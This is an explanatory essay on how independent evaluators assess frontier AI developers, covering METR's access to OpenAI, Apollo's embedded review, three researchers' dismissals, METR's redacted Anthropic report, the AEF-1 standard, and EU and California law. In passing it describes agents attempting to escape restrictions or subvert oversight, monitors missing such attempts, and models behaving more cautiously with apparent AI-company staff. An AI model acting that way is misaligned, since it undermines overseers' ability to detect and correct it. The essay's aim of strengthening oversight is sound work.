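Alignment here means that a model pursues the aims its developers intended. In October METR had proposed assessing it by working out the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, METR wrote that its researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That would include OpenAI's training code. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment it had agreed to was "less expansive".

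Limits on an assessor's access weaken a worst-case estimate more than a best-judgment estimate. Suppose an agent tries to escape its restrictions in one session out of 10,000. An assessor who reads 1,000 random sessions will get a good idea of how the agent usually behaves, but she has only about a 10% chance of seeing an escape attempt. For a 95% chance, she would need to read about 30,000. If she can see only the sessions that OpenAI's monitors flagged, she will miss any attempt that the monitors missed, however many sessions she reads.

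One of the four claims Apollo will examine is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". To support a claim like that, an assessor has to search almost everywhere and needs enough time to do it. After the attack on Hugging Face, the three outside investigators had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered much worse than a person's.

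Several researchers complained that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both the complaints and OpenAI's reply.

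The publication terms are better than the summer's. Apollo will write two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule on conversations protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a say over what is often the best evidence of how its staff actually work.

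Mowshowitz thought the four assessors were good choices and their work would be valuable, but that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. His assessment seems fair. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which are so loosely worded that almost any outside review would satisfy them.

Even evaluators with full access to a company's offices may not see how its models behave with ordinary users. Transluce found in August that models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and were somewhat more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies. An evaluator who tests a model from a company laptop should therefore repeat some of her tests while appearing to be a member of the public.

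### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

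Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, gave a similar account. He wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. All three warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

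OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement. The company also said it was about to sign contracts with outside assessors, which it did the following month.

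Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never saw any. Companies do have secrets that employees shouldn't share, even with a safety group. But even if all three deserved to lose their jobs, the dismissals could discourage OpenAI's staff from talking to assessors such as METR, because engineers now have a reason to answer difficult questions as briefly as possible.

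A company can reduce that fear by giving staff written rules, before the assessment starts, about what they may tell assessors. It should also promise not to punish anyone who follows them. OpenAI's list of approved employees makes clear who may talk, but it leaves everyone else with no private way to report a problem to an assessor. A confidential channel that the company can't monitor would fix that.

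### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows how much a company can remove without blocking anything. METR researchers spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

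METR arranged this assessment before Anthropic agreed to the October terms, under looser rules. Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and tell readers whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. According to the German text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the removed material included some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk.

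Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the danger worse.

His argument is awkward to answer because the information that would be dangerous to publish is also a commercial secret. He could be completely right about the roadmap, but Anthropic would have wanted to remove the material even if he were wrong. Somebody other than Anthropic should have made the decision.

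METR has no power to make Anthropic agree with an unfavorable assessment, or to make it act if it does agree. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought from her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

Under the White House accord, internal teams handle the response, overseen by an independent committee of the board. A contract could go further by requiring the company to answer each serious finding in writing within, say, 30 days, and to delay releasing the model concerned until it has done so. After the Hugging Face attack, METR also asked companies to log serious incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges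 independent root-cause investigations*.

### Taking no money

Donors fund METR, which states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It therefore had no fee to lose by criticising OpenAI over Hugging Face or Anthropic over the speed of its research. The companies do give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units they charge by.

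An evaluator can live on donations instead of fees from AI companies, but it still needs their permission to study unreleased models, and that puts it under stronger pressure than the fees would. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Donors may also care more about new findings from inside the companies than about another paper on public models.

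METR's record gives some reason for optimism. It published an unwelcome account of the Hugging Face attack in August, and OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR in November. But a company can respond to criticism by narrowing an evaluator's access instead of ending it, and outsiders couldn't easily tell that from an ordinary disagreement about scope.

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, tried to define independence in its open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators that no leading AI company owns or governs and that have no other significant business with one. They should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The Forum also asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them report where they disagree. Accenture's partnership with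 Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the condition about other business.

The Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, is about 19 pages long and has a checklist for evaluators to fill in. These are its main provisions on independence.

- Section 2.2 covers control. The company under assessment must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Section 2.4 covers disclosure. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that bear on the evaluation.
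- Section 2.4(3) covers shareholdings, including any stake that a competitor of the assessed company holds in the evaluator.
- Section 2.4(5) covers jobs. The evaluator must state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the assessed company or a direct competitor.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman reviewed these clauses in December and found gaps in most of them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the question about jobs covers only work done during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left the company a month earlier, recently finished consulting for it or has an offer to join it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

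Bak-Coleman gives two examples. Tom Cunningham, an economist who criticised OpenAI's handling of research on jobs when he left the company, moved to METR and worked on a report that assessed OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. One of the evaluators on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told readers something the checklist didn't require.

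Section 2.2 also doesn't stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. American heart associations are stricter when they write medical guidelines. They let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

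Bak-Coleman also complains that the standard is too lenient about ties through family, friends and colleagues, that donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. In an earlier post, he described how the Forum's members depend on money and staff from the AI industry, and people involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1.

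He is right about recent jobs, job offers and donors, and the Forum could cover all three by adding a few lines to its form. Banning people with these ties would be harder to justify. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and her knowledge of how AI companies operate is part of what makes METR useful. METR already struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Evaluators could instead disclose old jobs and keep anyone negotiating a new one off the assessment.

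Disclosure forms can't solve the problem of evaluators depending on a company for future access, because every evaluator would have to disclose the same dependence. Evaluators will stop worrying about losing access only when the company can't withdraw it.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to that. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer doesn't choose the experts, and the Act doesn't require it to pay them.

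The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In the Commission's draft rules, these means also include the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed this because it would reduce the chance of long disputes in court over what the Commission may see. The draft would give the Commission's experts a legal right to roughly the access that Altman promised voluntarily. Whether they can use it will depend on whether the Commission can hire enough people who know what to look for.

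The EU's code of practice also expects developers to bring in outside evaluators, but the developers choose them. The Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence to require of these evaluators (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

California has so far regulated the evaluators more than the developers. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. Evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they assess, as Bauer-Kahan pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, so developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

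Newsom left two harder questions to a group of experts due to report in November: whether the state should require the most powerful developers to have embedded evaluators, and whether it should define an adequate audit. Their answers matter more than the registry, because certificates alone did not make Gujarat's auditors honest.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. If developers hire and pay the auditors, the state will need a way to recheck the auditors' work from the start.

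A legal duty can also produce a useless audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a co-author, warns that organisations do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. The same is true of voluntary assessments that companies commission for publicity, so his warning is a reason to write the law carefully rather than do without one.

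### Four arrangements nobody has tried on AI developers

The simplest change would be to collect money from all the developers and pay evaluators from a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, could gather the founding members and provide the initial funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooling funds.

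Cost is not a serious obstacle. Four assessments a year for each of six developers, at $5 million apiece, would cost $120 million a year, while Anthropic alone has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing. But a fund that the companies control could still favour evaluators who are easy on all of them. A compulsory levy run by an independent board would be safer, with rates fixed several years ahead so that neither companies nor ministers could cut the budget after a bad report. Evaluators with guaranteed funding would still need access to the developers they assess.

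A regulator could make an evaluator less dependent on the developer she assesses by choosing her itself and requiring the developer to give her access. If it appointed her for a fixed term, say three years, and barred the developer from ending the appointment early, she would have less reason to soften her first report to win a second assignment. But a government that wants its AI companies to succeed may appoint a lenient evaluator. To limit this risk, the regulator should publish its reasons for each appointment, and the law should guarantee access for a second evaluator whom the regulator didn't choose.

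Two teams that study the same system separately can also estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably finds about half of all faults, which suggests a total of 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. If only three faults were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 100, with 68 still undiscovered.

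This works only if the teams are independent and every fault is about equally easy to find. Usually some faults are obvious and both teams find them, which makes the estimate of what remains too low. That estimate is still more informative than one team's list, which doesn't show how many faults the team missed. OpenAI's four assessors are mostly studying different questions, so their results can't be compared this way. Using two teams also costs twice as much and lets twice as many people see the developer's secrets, so it makes sense to save duplicate assessments for the models that worry people most.

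The last proposal is to publish every report by default and let someone other than the company decide what to remove. A columnist in the Financial Express suggested having an independent reviewer with security expertise remove details that could help people do harm. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement.

This would have helped with METR's November report. A reviewer might have agreed with McCandlish that some of the evidence was a roadmap for rivals, and let METR publish the rest. If so, a second evaluator or a government institute could have read the full version and told the public whether it reached the same conclusion as METR. The reviewer would need protection from the same pressures as the evaluator, so the company shouldn't choose or pay the reviewer either.

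Of the four, guaranteed access for a fixed term looks the most valuable, because the hope of being invited back affects even evaluators who take no money. Independent review of redactions would be the easiest to start, since a company could agree to it without waiting for a law.

### A checklist, applied to METR's report on Anthropic

The answers in this table describe the assessment METR published in November 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* confirms the main facts about its funding and access.

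| Question | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Who pays, and can the payment depend on the result? | Donors pay. Anthropic pays no fee but has given METR free access and tokens. |
| Who picked the assessor, and who can drop it? | Anthropic invited METR and could decline to invite it again. |
| Do the assessors have past, present or possible future ties to the company? | One was discussing a job with Anthropic. |
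| Could they see enough to answer the question? | Mostly yes. They had about eleven weeks, internal data and interviews with staff. |
| Who decided what to publish? | METR decided its conclusions. Anthropic could remove any non-public evidence. |
| Can readers tell what is missing? | Partly. METR listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. |
| Can anyone else check the work? | Not from the public version. |
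| Does a bad result oblige anyone to act? | METR can't require a response. Anthropic promised its own analysis. |

Anthropic's interests don't obviously explain the result. A finding that its models are improving twice as fast might alarm legislators, but it might also please investors just before a share offering. Readers can reasonably treat METR's figure as the honest best judgment of people who saw a great deal and whose conclusions Anthropic could not change, but not as verified, because the evidence another team would need to confirm or reject it is still inside the company.
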